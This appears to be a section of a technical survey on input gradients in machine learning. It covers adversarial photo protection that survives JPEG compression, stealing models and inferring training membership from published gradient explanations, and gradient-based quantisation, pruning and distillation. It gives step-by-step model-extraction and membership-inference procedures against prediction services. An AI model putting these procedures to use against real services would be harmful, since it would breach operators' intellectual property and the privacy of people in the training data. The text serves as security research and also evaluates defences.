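Attackers now have standard ways to optimise through JPEG, and engineers use differentiable versions of it to save bits. People can use the same technique to protect photographs they publish. DreamBooth, a method for personalising image generators, can learn a person's face from four to eight photographs, which makes it easy to produce fake images of that person. Several protection tools add small adversarial changes to photographs before publication to make this training fail. But social media platforms recompress uploads with JPEG, which removes part of the protection.

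*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes compression in the search for these changes. Its PGD attack, with a budget of 8/255, is designed to raise the image generator's loss on the compressed photograph. The attack uses the straight-through estimator, which rounds normally on the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity on the backward pass. The lowest JPEG quality in the search falls gradually from 95 to 50, so that strong compression does not destabilise the early steps.

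They present this as the first method to make adversarial changes survive JPEG by sending gradients through the compression. But Das and colleagues had already described an attack by Shin and Song that used a differentiable approximation of JPEG and optimised over several quality levels. The backward pass is also almost the same as in Athalye's attack. The decoder exactly reverses the colour conversion and the DCT, so treating rounding as the identity makes the derivative of the whole pipeline the identity too, apart from any clipping of pixel values. The gradient still depends on which frequencies survive, because the forward pass computes the loss on the compressed image.

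The method scored 91.3%, compared with about 35% for the baseline, on a combined measure of how well the direction and size of the changes survive compression. It also raised the generator's loss more than PhotoGuard, an earlier protection tool, at all nine JPEG qualities tested, by 0.125 on average. This is weak evidence of protection, because the study used only four photographs and the standard deviation of its repeated loss measurements was about as large as the average gain. At five of the nine qualities, photographs protected by PhotoGuard had a lower loss than unprotected ones, so the loss may be an unreliable measure. Fardin and colleagues had not yet tested whether DreamBooth fails to learn a face from the protected photographs.

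## What published input gradients reveal about a model and its data, from 2018

The attackers described so far computed input gradients themselves, on the target model or a substitute. Some operators send gradients to users with each prediction. Users can exploit these gradients to copy the model or to work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

### Why a service would release gradients

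The most common reason to publish input gradients is to explain predictions. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a prediction, and the simplest kind is a picture of the input gradient. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) lists several benefits of explanations, such as helping developers find errors and helping people understand decisions that go against them. It adds that the EU's data protection law, which gives people rights over automated decisions, made the need for explanations more urgent. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) notes that Google Cloud offered gradient-based explanations.

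The other reason is compression. A camera that sends images to a model on a server saves the most bits if it drops the details that the model doesn't need, and the server can return input gradients to show which details those are. Whoever controls the camera then receives the same information as a customer who asks for explanations. Even a quantisation table computed from gradients contains some of this information.

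### Copying a small model exactly

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies how a user can reconstruct a model by submitting any input and receiving the model's output and input gradient. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals them. For the logistic classifier in the running example, the service would return the probability p ≈ 0.731 and its gradient (0.393, −0.197, 0.098, 0). Dividing the gradient by p(1 − p) ≈ 0.197 gives the weights (2, −1, 0.5, 0). A user who sees only probabilities gets one equation per query and so needs four queries to find the four weights. For a classifier of this kind on 784-pixel MNIST images, Milli and colleagues report that one query is enough with gradients, compared with 784 without them.

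They then proved a result for networks with d inputs and one layer of h hidden ReLU units,

f(x) = c₁ max(a₁ · x, 0) + … + c_h max(a_h · x, 0),

where aᵢ holds the weights into hidden unit i and cᵢ is its weight to the output. Each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in the input space. Between boundaries the gradient is constant, because it is the sum of cᵢaᵢ over the active units. Crossing a boundary adds or removes one term, so the gradient jumps by exactly that unit's contribution. The attack finds these jumps:

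1. Pick a random line through the input space and query the gradient at two distant points on it.
2. Query the midpoint and keep a half whose two ends have different gradients. Repeat until the ends are so close that probably only one boundary lies between them.
3. Subtract the two gradients. The difference is cᵢaᵢ for one unit, apart from an unknown sign.
4. Continue along the line until all h units are known.
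5. Query the output at 2h suitable points and solve the resulting linear equations for the signs.

In an earlier variant of the running example, a hidden unit adds 10 · max(0, 0.15 − x₁) to the logit. The logit's gradient is (2, −1, 0.5, 0) at x₁ = 0.5 and (−8, −1, 0.5, 0) at x₁ = 0. The difference, (−10, 0, 0, 0), gives the unit's weights. Five midpoint queries between these points place the boundary between x₁ = 0.141 and 0.156. If the service also returns the logits, the attacker can calculate that the two linear pieces meet at exactly x₁ = 0.15.

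Each search takes a number of steps that grows only with log h, so the whole attack needs about h log h queries. The network has dh + h weights and each output is a single number, so an attacker who sees only outputs needs on the order of dh queries. Milli and colleagues also showed that this attacker can run the same search with finite differences, using about dh log h queries. Withholding the gradient therefore doesn't prevent the attack, but it multiplies the number of queries needed by about d.

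The theorem assumes that the vectors aᵢ are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. It also applies only to networks with one hidden layer and no constant terms, and it requires exact gradients.

### Copying larger networks approximately

For practical networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's outputs and input gradients. The gradient part of the loss is the squared distance between the two models' input gradients, so minimising it requires double backpropagation, which is also used to train models with a gradient penalty. The attacker knew the target's architecture and had up to 10,000 unlabelled images of the right kind.

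| Target network | Data | Reduction in queries when the service returns gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | about 1,000 times |
| Two layers | MNIST | about 100 times |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | about 100 times (10 queries instead of 1,000 for 95% accuracy) |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | about 100 times (100 queries instead of 10,000) |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | about 10 times, to reach 75% accuracy |

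The advantage of gradients over ordinary answers shrinks as networks grow. A gradient for a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, but for the two largest networks it helped the attacker only about as much as ten ordinary answers. The advantage also depends on what the attacker knows about the architecture. Gradients still reduced the number of queries by a factor of ten when the attacker used a VGG11 to copy a ResNet-18, but helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

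Gradients helped attackers more when they lacked suitable images. Ten random-noise queries with gradients produced a copy of the MNIST convolutional network with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 without gradients produced one with 71%. For the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the corresponding accuracies were 50% with gradients and 11% without, the latter close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

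### MEGEX and extraction without data

Random noise is a poor substitute for real images, so some attacks train a second network, the generator, to produce queries on which the copy and the target give different outputs. The copy learns to match the target's outputs on these queries. Training the generator requires the gradient of the difference between the two outputs with respect to the input, which depends on the target's input gradient. Earlier attacks estimated the target's gradient by finite differences along random directions, while Miura and colleagues took it from the service's explanations.

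They tested this attack, MEGEX, by training a ResNet-18 to copy a ResNet-34 with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared it with DFME, an otherwise similar attack that doesn't use explanations.

| Queries | Copy's accuracy with gradients (MEGEX) | Copy's accuracy without gradients (DFME) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

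MEGEX saves only one query in seven per round of training, so most of the gain must come from replacing a crude estimate with the exact gradient. The gain may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the DFME paper reported a higher accuracy for its own attack, 88.1% at 20 million queries. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, both attacks reached 92.5% with 2 million queries, so gradients made no difference there. With a loss based on probabilities instead of logits, MEGEX reached only 72.1% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries, which Miura and colleagues attribute to vanishing gradients.

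Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, cite the 2024 version of MEGEX, in which MEGEX needed 2.5 million queries to match the accuracy DFME reached with 20 million. They caution that these query counts are still large and do not show that every service with gradient explanations can be exploited with few queries. Twenty million queries is 400 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set. Miura and colleagues also restarted any run in which the copy was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries, and a real attacker's total would have to include the queries used in those failed runs.

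An attacker who successfully copies a model gets free predictions from the copy. The attacker can also compute the copy's input gradients without limit, which makes transfer attacks on the original easier.

### Was this record in the training data?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the training set has the same disease. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) found that input gradients can reveal membership. Training pushes the training examples away from the decision boundary, into regions where the predicted probabilities change little, so these examples tend to have smaller gradients than new ones.

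In the running example, the gradient of the probability has an L1 norm of 0.688 at the original input, where the logit is 1. At a second input, with a logit of 5, the norm is 0.023, about thirty times smaller, so the attacker would guess that the second input was a training example. The gradient of the logit would not help, because it is the same at every input.

Shokri and colleagues' attack measures the variance of the gradient's entries and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold. They report that the L1 norm works equally well. They tested six datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members:

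- The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records from Texas with 6,170. Both models were badly overfitted, with accuracy on new records 25 and 46 percentage points lower than on training records.
- It did no better than guessing on census records and on records of diabetic patients, where there was little overfitting.
- It was ineffective on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 despite heavy overfitting, because gradients vary so much from one image to another.

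If the attacker already knew the model's loss on a record, the gradient added nothing. It is therefore most useful when the service returns only a label and an explanation.

The failure on images was due to a weakness in the attack. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) replaced the single threshold with a separate test for each image. The attacker trains many similar models, some with the image and some without it, and checks which group's gradient norms are closer to the target's. The targets were vision transformers fine-tuned on standard image sets. On CIFAR-10, this attack identified 9.3% of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. The single threshold identified about 0.1%, no better than chance. The share identified by the new attack ranged from about 1% for traffic signs to about 20% for photographs of food,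 though the food figure has a wide margin of error. The attack is demanding, since it requires extra training runs and data similar to the target's.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods and reported up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work. That figure may partly reflect the attack's ability to tell two kinds of image apart, because the non-members used to train it came from a different distribution than the members. When both came from the same distribution, the attack identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of members at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is close to guessing for several methods.

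Oksuz and colleagues also point out that few studies isolate what the explanation contributes. A 2024 attack by Han Liu and colleagues uses explanations to decide which pixels to change, then measures how quickly the model loses confidence. *TIER* (2026) describes it as the state of the art. But a version without explanations also beat older attacks by a wide margin, so much of the improvement came from the many extra queries.

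Explanations can also expose the input they explain, even if it was never in the training set. Some services multiply each gradient entry by the corresponding input value. For the logit in the running example, this gives (1.0, −0.2, 0.2, 0). Anyone who has these products and knows the weights can recover the first three input values by division. The fourth cannot be recovered this way because its weight is zero.

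### Defences and what they cost

Ben Hmida and colleagues clip the largest entries of an explanation, set the smallest to zero and add random noise to the rest. This cut the leakage they had measured by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. They measured usefulness by how stable explanations are when the input changes slightly, which doesn't show whether people can still learn anything from them. The method has no mathematical guarantee.

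Adding fresh noise to each answer is weak protection against copying, because an attacker can average it away. Suppose the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each entry of the probability gradient in the running example. An attacker can estimate each weight with a typical error of 0.5 from one answer, and 0.05 from the average of 100 answers. Returning the same noise for repeated inputs doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can vary the input slightly.

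SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input to make saliency maps clearer, hindered some attacks more than others. Shokri and colleagues' membership attack did no better than guessing when it used SmoothGrad, but Milli and colleagues could copy models almost as easily with SmoothGrad as with raw gradients. Oksuz and colleagues report that SmoothGrad weakened MEGEX on CIFAR-10 but not on simpler images.

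**Coarser explanations.** A service can publish less than the full gradient. Many saliency maps show only its absolute values, but this protects a simple model very little. In the running example, an attacker who knows there is no constant term can use the absolute values and the probability to narrow the weights to two possible sets, and can then identify the right set with one more query.

Publishing only a ranking of the most important features seems safer than publishing gradients. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tabular data with LIME and SHAP, two methods that score features without returning a gradient. Across six datasets, attackers who used the rankings to choose which features to change had no consistent advantage over attackers who chose at random. Magara and colleagues point out that a gradient gives a direction in the input space, which a ranking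 does not. But their attack copied models effectively without any explanations, so publishing only a ranking avoids making copying easier but does not prevent it. A ranking is also less useful than a gradient to a device that compresses data, which needs an estimate of how much error each part of the input can tolerate.

A limit of a few thousand queries per customer would stop MEGEX but not an attack that needs only ten, and attackers can get around a limit by spreading their queries over several accounts. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring, altered outputs and restricted access as the main options for commercial services, and notes that protection reduces service quality.

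Differentially private training limits how much any single record can influence the model, usually by clipping each record's weight gradient and adding noise. The same limit applies to explanations computed from the model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, private training reduced their attack to little better than guessing and largely preserved the model's accuracy, although the weaker privacy settings left some leakage on CIFAR-10. They did not test whether the explanations remained useful, and Oksuz and colleagues cite other experiments in which private training substantially damaged both accuracy and explanations. The protection covers only training records, so a customer can still copy a privately trained model from its input gradients, and a leaked explanation can still expose the input it describes.

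## Input gradients in quantising, pruning and distilling networks, from 2018

Compression introduces errors into a network's weights and into the values that pass between its layers. To limit the damage from these errors, researchers from 2018 onwards used gradient methods developed for attacks and defences. They also tested whether compressed networks are easier to attack.

### Rounding as a bounded perturbation

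Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest value on a grid. If neighbouring grid values are s apart, rounding moves each weight by at most s/2, so the perturbation has an L∞ norm of at most s/2. By the dual-norm rule, rounding raises the loss, to first order, by at most s/2 times the L1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the weights.

Rounding the running example's weights, (2, −1, 0.5, 0), to multiples of 0.6 gives (1.8, −1.2, 0.6, 0). The logit falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and the loss rises by 0.028. Rounding changes each weight by at most 0.3, and the weight gradient, (−0.134, −0.054, −0.108, −0.242), has an L1 norm of 0.538, so the largest possible first-order rise is 0.3 × 0.538 ≈ 0.161. The actual rise is much smaller because the rounding errors are not chosen to increase the loss. The effects of the second and third errors on the logit cancel out, and the fourth weight, which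 has the largest gradient, is already a multiple of 0.6.

The same rule covers activations, because the gradient with respect to a layer's output is the input gradient of the remaining layers.

### An L1 gradient penalty for every bit width

*Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues, 2020) turned this rule into a training method. The aim was one set of weights that a device could round to different precisions, for example to 4 bits when its battery is low. The usual method, quantisation-aware training, rounds the weights during training and uses the straight-through estimator for the backward pass. The network then adapts to one rounding grid and may do badly on others.

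Their training loss is

L + λ ( Σ ‖∇L with respect to Wₗ‖₁ + Σ ‖∇L with respect to yₗ‖₁ ),

where Wₗ holds the weights of layer l, yₗ holds its activations, and the sums run over the layers. Unlike the penalties of Drucker and Le Cun and their successors, this one uses gradients with respect to weights and activations, and it leaves out the gradient with respect to the image. The step size s only multiplies the norm in the first-order bound, so a small norm helps at every bit width.

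The penalty needs double backpropagation, and it slowed training by far more than the factor of two that Etmann counted for an input-gradient penalty. One pass through CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) took 3 minutes 29 seconds instead of 24 seconds. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore used the penalty only for the last 15 passes or for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies for a convolutional network similar to VGG, with 4-bit activations in every column except the first.

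| Training | No rounding | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.49% | 79.10% | 78.84% | 11.47% |
| L2 gradient penalty | 91.88% | 86.64% | 86.14% | 63.93% |
| L1 gradient penalty | 92.63% | 89.74% | 89.78% | 85.99% |
| Fine-tuned for 8-bit weights | – | 91.28% | 89.99% | 32.83% |
| Fine-tuned for 4-bit weights | – | – | – | 89.79% |

Fine-tuning a network for the bit width it will use works best, but a network fine-tuned for 8-bit weights fails at 4 bits. The L1 penalty gives good accuracy at all three settings. It helps ResNet-18 less, raising its accuracy with 4-bit weights from 83.98% to 87.62%.

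On ImageNet, the penalty raised ResNet-18's accuracy at 6 bits from 63.80% to 66.39%, but at 4 bits the network got fewer than 1% of images right with or without it. A stronger penalty raised accuracy at 4 bits to 55.32% but lowered accuracy without rounding from 69.70% to 64.02%. Using one set of weights at every precision therefore meant a substantial loss of accuracy on this harder task.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the L1 penalty's advantage over the L2 penalty to the length of the rounding error. With n weights and independent errors, this length is about s√(n/12), so the L2 norm of the gradient would have to shrink like 1/√n to keep the worst-case change bounded. But the worst case occurs only when the errors align with the gradient, which is rare for rounding errors. If the errors are independent with mean zero, the typical first-order change is s/√12 times the L2 norm of the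 gradient. In the running example this is 0.052, about a third of the worst case. The experiments therefore support the L1 penalty better than the theory does.

The penalty also ignores curvature. Alizadeh and colleagues note that finding the worst second-order change is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. When they added noise the size of 4-bit rounding errors to ResNet-18's weights, the first-order prediction correlated strongly with the actual rise in loss.

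### Defensive Quantization

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that rounding a network's activations can make it more vulnerable to attack, even though rounding an image's pixels can erase a small attack. Rounding the activations of two CIFAR-10 networks to 5 bits hardly affected their accuracy on unaltered images. Under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, however, the rounded networks were about 25 and 9 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

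To find out why, they compared the first layer's output for original and attacked images, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the difference for attack budgets up to about 3 grey levels and increased it for larger ones. As with rounded pixels, small differences usually disappear, but larger ones often cross a rounding threshold and grow.

The attack's perturbation starts small but grows from layer to layer, so by the deeper layers it is large enough to cross thresholds. If each of ten layers multiplied it by 1.5, it would end up about 58 times larger. Lin and colleagues found that this growth was worse in networks with fewer bits.

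Their remedy is to limit each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer's constant is at most 1, the distance between two inputs can't grow as they pass through the network. The network's constant also limits the length of its gradient at every input, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at the training points.

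For a linear layer and the L2 norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. Computing it at every training step would take too long, so Lin and colleagues add the penalty

(β/2) Σ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. If WᵀW = I, all singular values are 1 and the layer preserves lengths. The table shows the accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255.

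| Activations | Ordinary quantisation | Defensive Quantization (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 9.0% | 51.3% |

With the penalty, rounding slightly improved accuracy under attack instead of reducing it. The penalty also made coarse quantisation practical. With 1-bit activations, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 42.0% to 95.8%.

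These figures overstate the protection because FGSM is a weak attack. Under PGD at 8/255, a network with 1-bit activations and the penalty kept only 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for an ordinary network. Defensive Quantization was more useful when combined with PGD adversarial training, where it raised accuracy under the same attack from 44% to 50%.

Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results do not fully support their claim that their method consistently improves robustness to transferred examples. Without adversarial training, the method lowered accuracy on PGD examples made on another network from 64% to 50%.

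Alizadeh and colleagues object that the penalty pushes every singular value towards 1, when keeping them from exceeding 1 would be enough. They also tested whether the penalty preserves accuracy after rounding. It raised their VGG-like network's accuracy with 4-bit weights from 11.47% to 30.86%, but slightly lowered ResNet-18's.

### Quantised networks that only appear robust

Quantised networks may owe their apparent robustness to gradient masking. Lin and colleagues checked for this in an earlier defence that applied the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs, before rounding the activations. They trained three versions of ResNet-18 on PGD examples from CIFAR-10. The quantised versions had 2-bit activations, and one of them used ReLU6, which caps its output at 6, instead of tanh.

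| Network | No attack | White-box PGD | PGD examples from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Quantised with tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| Quantised with ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The black-box attack reduced the tanh network's accuracy to 61.57%, lower than the white-box attack did, although this network appears to be by far the most robust under white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list a stronger black-box attack as a warning sign of gradient masking. The ReLU6 network does not show this sign, which suggests that tanh caused most of the masking.

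*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compared several attacks on networks quantised to 1 to 4 bits. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for the 1-bit networks. The SPSA and ZOO attacks estimate gradients from the network's outputs.

| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations |
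|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% |
| Iterated FGSM | 7% | 7% | 66% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% |

Rounding only the weights made no clear difference. Rounding the activations as well stopped FGSM and its iterated version, but the Carlini and Wagner attack still reduced accuracy to 11%.

ZOO failed even though it does not use the network's own gradients. It estimates them by changing one pixel at a time slightly and measuring the effect on the output. Suppose we round the running example's inputs to multiples of 0.25 and estimate the logit's slope by moving the first input up and down by 0.01. Around 0.5, both values round to 0.5 and the estimated slope is 0. Around 0.375, they round to 0.25 and 0.5, and the estimate is 25. Without rounding, the slope is 2. An attack that estimates gradients by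 finite differences can therefore fail on a quantised network for the same reason as a gradient attack, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, traced another form of masking to vanishing gradients. Many of their binary networks, in which every weight is either −1 or 1, kept much of their accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while full-precision networks kept almost none. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 47% with binary weights and 78% with binary weights and activations. After 20 random restarts, it was still 38% and 59%, respectively.

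One cause is that the networks are so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero. Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the logits by a positive number β before computing the loss, which changes the gradient but not the predicted class. In the running example, the computed gradient was zero after the weights were multiplied by 100. Setting β = 0.01 returns the logit to 1.0 and the gradient to (−0.538, 0.269, −0.134, 0).

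They offer two ways to choose β. One sets the average singular value of the scaled Jacobian to 1, while keeping the correct class's probability at most 0.99. The other picks the β for which the input gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the input. With either choice, PGD reduced the accuracy of both binary VGG-16 networks to 0.02% or less.

Gupta and Ajanthan saw masking from binary weights alone, but Bernhard and colleagues did not. The first and last layers may explain the difference. Bernhard and colleagues never rounded them, while Gupta and Ajanthan made every layer binary in their CIFAR networks. On ImageNet, where binary networks usually keep these layers at full precision, Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking, and ordinary PGD succeeded every time.

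### Distilling by matching gradients

A distilled student matches its teacher's outputs on the training images, but many different functions produce the same outputs on those images. In the running example, a student with weights (0, 0, 2.5, 0) gives the same logit, 1.0, as the original classifier but uses only the third input.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, also train the student to match the teacher's Jacobian. They showed that this is equivalent to ordinary distillation with small random noise added to the inputs. Let T and S be one output of the teacher and the student, and let ξ be noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each input value. To first order, the noise changes the difference between the outputs by ξ · (∇T − ∇S). Squaring the new difference and averaging over the noise removes the cross term, which leaves

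average of (T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ))² ≈ (T(x) − S(x))² + σ²‖∇ₓT(x) − ∇ₓS(x)‖₂².

The first term is the usual distillation loss and the second is the gradient-matching loss. In the example, the outputs agree at x, but the gradients differ by (2, −1, −2, 0), which has a squared length of 9, so noise with σ = 0.1 produces an average squared difference of 0.09 between the outputs. This applies Bishop's argument about noise to the teacher's outputs instead of the training labels. Milli and colleagues used a similar loss to copy a model from its explanations, so the gradients used to compress a model can also help an attacker steal it.

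Srinivas and Fleuret tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They distilled a nine-layer network with 64.78% accuracy into a four-layer one. To save computation, they matched only the gradient of the correct class's output. All the student networks in the table also trained on the correct labels.

| Training images per class | Outputs matched | Outputs and gradients matched |
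|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.13% | 13.78% |
| 5 | 26.97% | 33.39% |
| 10 | 33.92% | 39.55% |
| 50 | 46.47% | 49.49% |
| 100 | 50.92% | 52.43% |
| 500 (all) | 56.65% | 54.57% |

Matching gradients helped most with 5 or 10 images per class and reduced accuracy when the student had the full training set. This fits the theory, since slopes add the most information when there are few points. The method is therefore less attractive for ordinary compression, where engineers usually still have the training data.

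### Transferring robustness through gradients

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, used gradient matching to transfer robustness from an adversarially trained teacher network to a student trained only on unaltered images. The student learns to classify the images while making its input gradients resemble the teacher's. Its loss includes the squared distance between the two networks' gradients and a term from a discriminator, a separate network trained to identify which of the two produced a gradient.

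The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies under L∞ PGD at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The two students taught from it differ only in how the researchers enlarged the images for the teacher.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% |
| Gradients from an MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 56.9% | 43.5% | not reported |
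| Gradients from a Tiny-ImageNet teacher, standard enlargement | 88.7% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Gradients from a Tiny-ImageNet teacher, learned enlargement | 93.2% | 44.5% | 32.4% | 18.7% |

With standard enlargement, the student came within about two percentage points of adversarial training, and each pass through the data took less than half as long (347 seconds compared with 815). Short attacks are unreliable here, because with learned enlargement, accuracy fell from 44.5% after 10 steps to 18.7% after 100. The MNIST student's accuracy was also falling quickly when the test stopped at 20 steps.

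Another reason to doubt the MNIST result is that a version of the MNIST teacher fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had almost no robustness on this task to pass on. It classified only 33.4% of unaltered images correctly, and 0.1% after 20 steps of PGD. Chan and colleagues suggest that the student is free to learn features the teacher lacks. Gradient masking is another possible explanation, and a test with AutoAttack could help to settle the question. None of these students was smaller than its teacher, so the experiments do not show how much robustness would survive compression.

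Hernandez, Chang and Nordling (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation*, used integrated gradients, an explanation method, to compress a network without trying to make it robust. The method averages the input gradient along a straight path from a black image to the real one and multiplies the average by the pixel values. For a linear function such as the running example's logit, this is the gradient multiplied by the input. They computed integrated-gradient maps from the teacher once, before training, and blended them into a tenth of the student's training images to highlight the pixels that influenced the teacher's output.

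The student had 4.1 times fewer weights than its teacher, MobileNet-V2, and ran about ten times faster. On CIFAR-10 the teacher's accuracy was 93.91%. The student reached 91.43% with ordinary training, 92.29% with distillation, 92.01% with the maps and 92.45% with both. Adding the maps to distillation gained 0.16 percentage points, or 16 of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. Hernandez and colleagues say the combined gain was greater than the sum of the separate gains, but it was 1.02 points and the separate gains add up to 1.44.

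### Pruning by sensitivity

Gradients can also indicate which parts of a network to remove. If changing a hidden unit's activation hardly changes the outputs across many training images, the network can probably do without that unit. Applying the same test to inputs would remove the running example's fourth input and its weight.

The gradient with respect to a weight can be a misleading guide to whether to remove it. A method that keeps the weights with the largest gradients would keep the fourth weight, although it is already zero. Removing a weight w changes it by −w, so −w times its gradient is a better first-order estimate of the effect on the loss. For the four weights, this gives 0.269, −0.054, 0.054 and 0. The estimate for the fourth is correct, since removing it changes nothing. Other estimates can be rough because removal is often a large change. Removing the first weight raises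 the loss by 0.380, compared with the estimate of 0.269.

O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, use weight gradients for a different purpose. Their method works as follows:

1. Make PGD examples from the training images.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on these examples with respect to each weight, and add it up over the examples.
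3. Remove the weights with the largest positive totals.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network.

The method is meant to remove the weights that contribute most to the attack's success. It is greedy because it uses only the gradient and doesn't account for anything else, including the weight's sign. If the gradient is positive, lowering the weight reduces the loss. But removing a negative weight raises it to zero, which to first order increases the loss and makes the attack more successful.

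They pruned four CIFAR-10 network architectures to between a half and a thirty-second of their original size. The pruned networks classified PGD adversarial examples made on the unpruned network almost as accurately as unaltered images, but did not resist attacks made directly on them. Pruning had shifted the decision boundaries away from the old adversarial examples, but new ones were still easy to find. They made the the adversarial examples from the same training images they had used for pruning, so protection on new images may be weaker.

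### Does compression weaken robustness?

An ordinarily trained network has close to zero accuracy under PGD at 8/255 even before compression, so it has little robustness to lose, and any apparent gain afterwards is probably gradient masking. The extra damage that Lin and colleagues found shows up only under weaker attacks such as FGSM. Adversarially trained networks are therefore more informative about how compression affects robustness.

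For these networks, the loss of accuracy depends on how far the compression goes. Lin and colleagues' 2-bit ReLU6 network was 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the full-precision one under white-box PGD and 6.1 points less accurate on transferred examples, but it was also 4.5 points less accurate without an attack. Gupta and Ajanthan tested adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks under their strongest attacks, where the full-precision network was 47.2% accurate and three networks with binary weights were between 39.3% and 42.1% accurate.

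Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, studied the training that usually follows compression. They compressed ResNet-18 networks either by removing the filters with the smallest weights or by rounding the networks to 8 bits. They then fine-tuned the networks on ordinary images or adversarial examples. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under attack at 8/255.

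| Original training | Compression | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | pruned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary | 8 bits | 0.1% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Adversarial | pruned | 35.3% | 3.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial | 8 bits | 58.1% | 4.0% | 57.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced robustness far more than rounding to 8 bits did. The network lost nearly all its robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered images rose to about 90%, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would miss the loss. Adversarial fine-tuning prevented this loss, and three passes through the data were enough. On CIFAR-10, it took about 10 minutes for a compressed network, compared with 118 minutes for full adversarial training.

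The claim that adversarial fine-tuning matches full adversarial training needs more support. In tests on larger networks with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, a fully adversarially trained wide residual network had 20.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a fine-tuned 8-bit one had 20.8%. Both are far below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for PGD training, so the fully trained network is a weak baseline.

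Some of the figures for quantised networks may also reflect masking. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, a small fine-tuned 8-bit network was 84.93% accurate both with and without an attack, which suggests that the attack failed or the figure is wrong. A larger 8-bit network on the same data was only 11.25% accurate under the AutoAttack methods.

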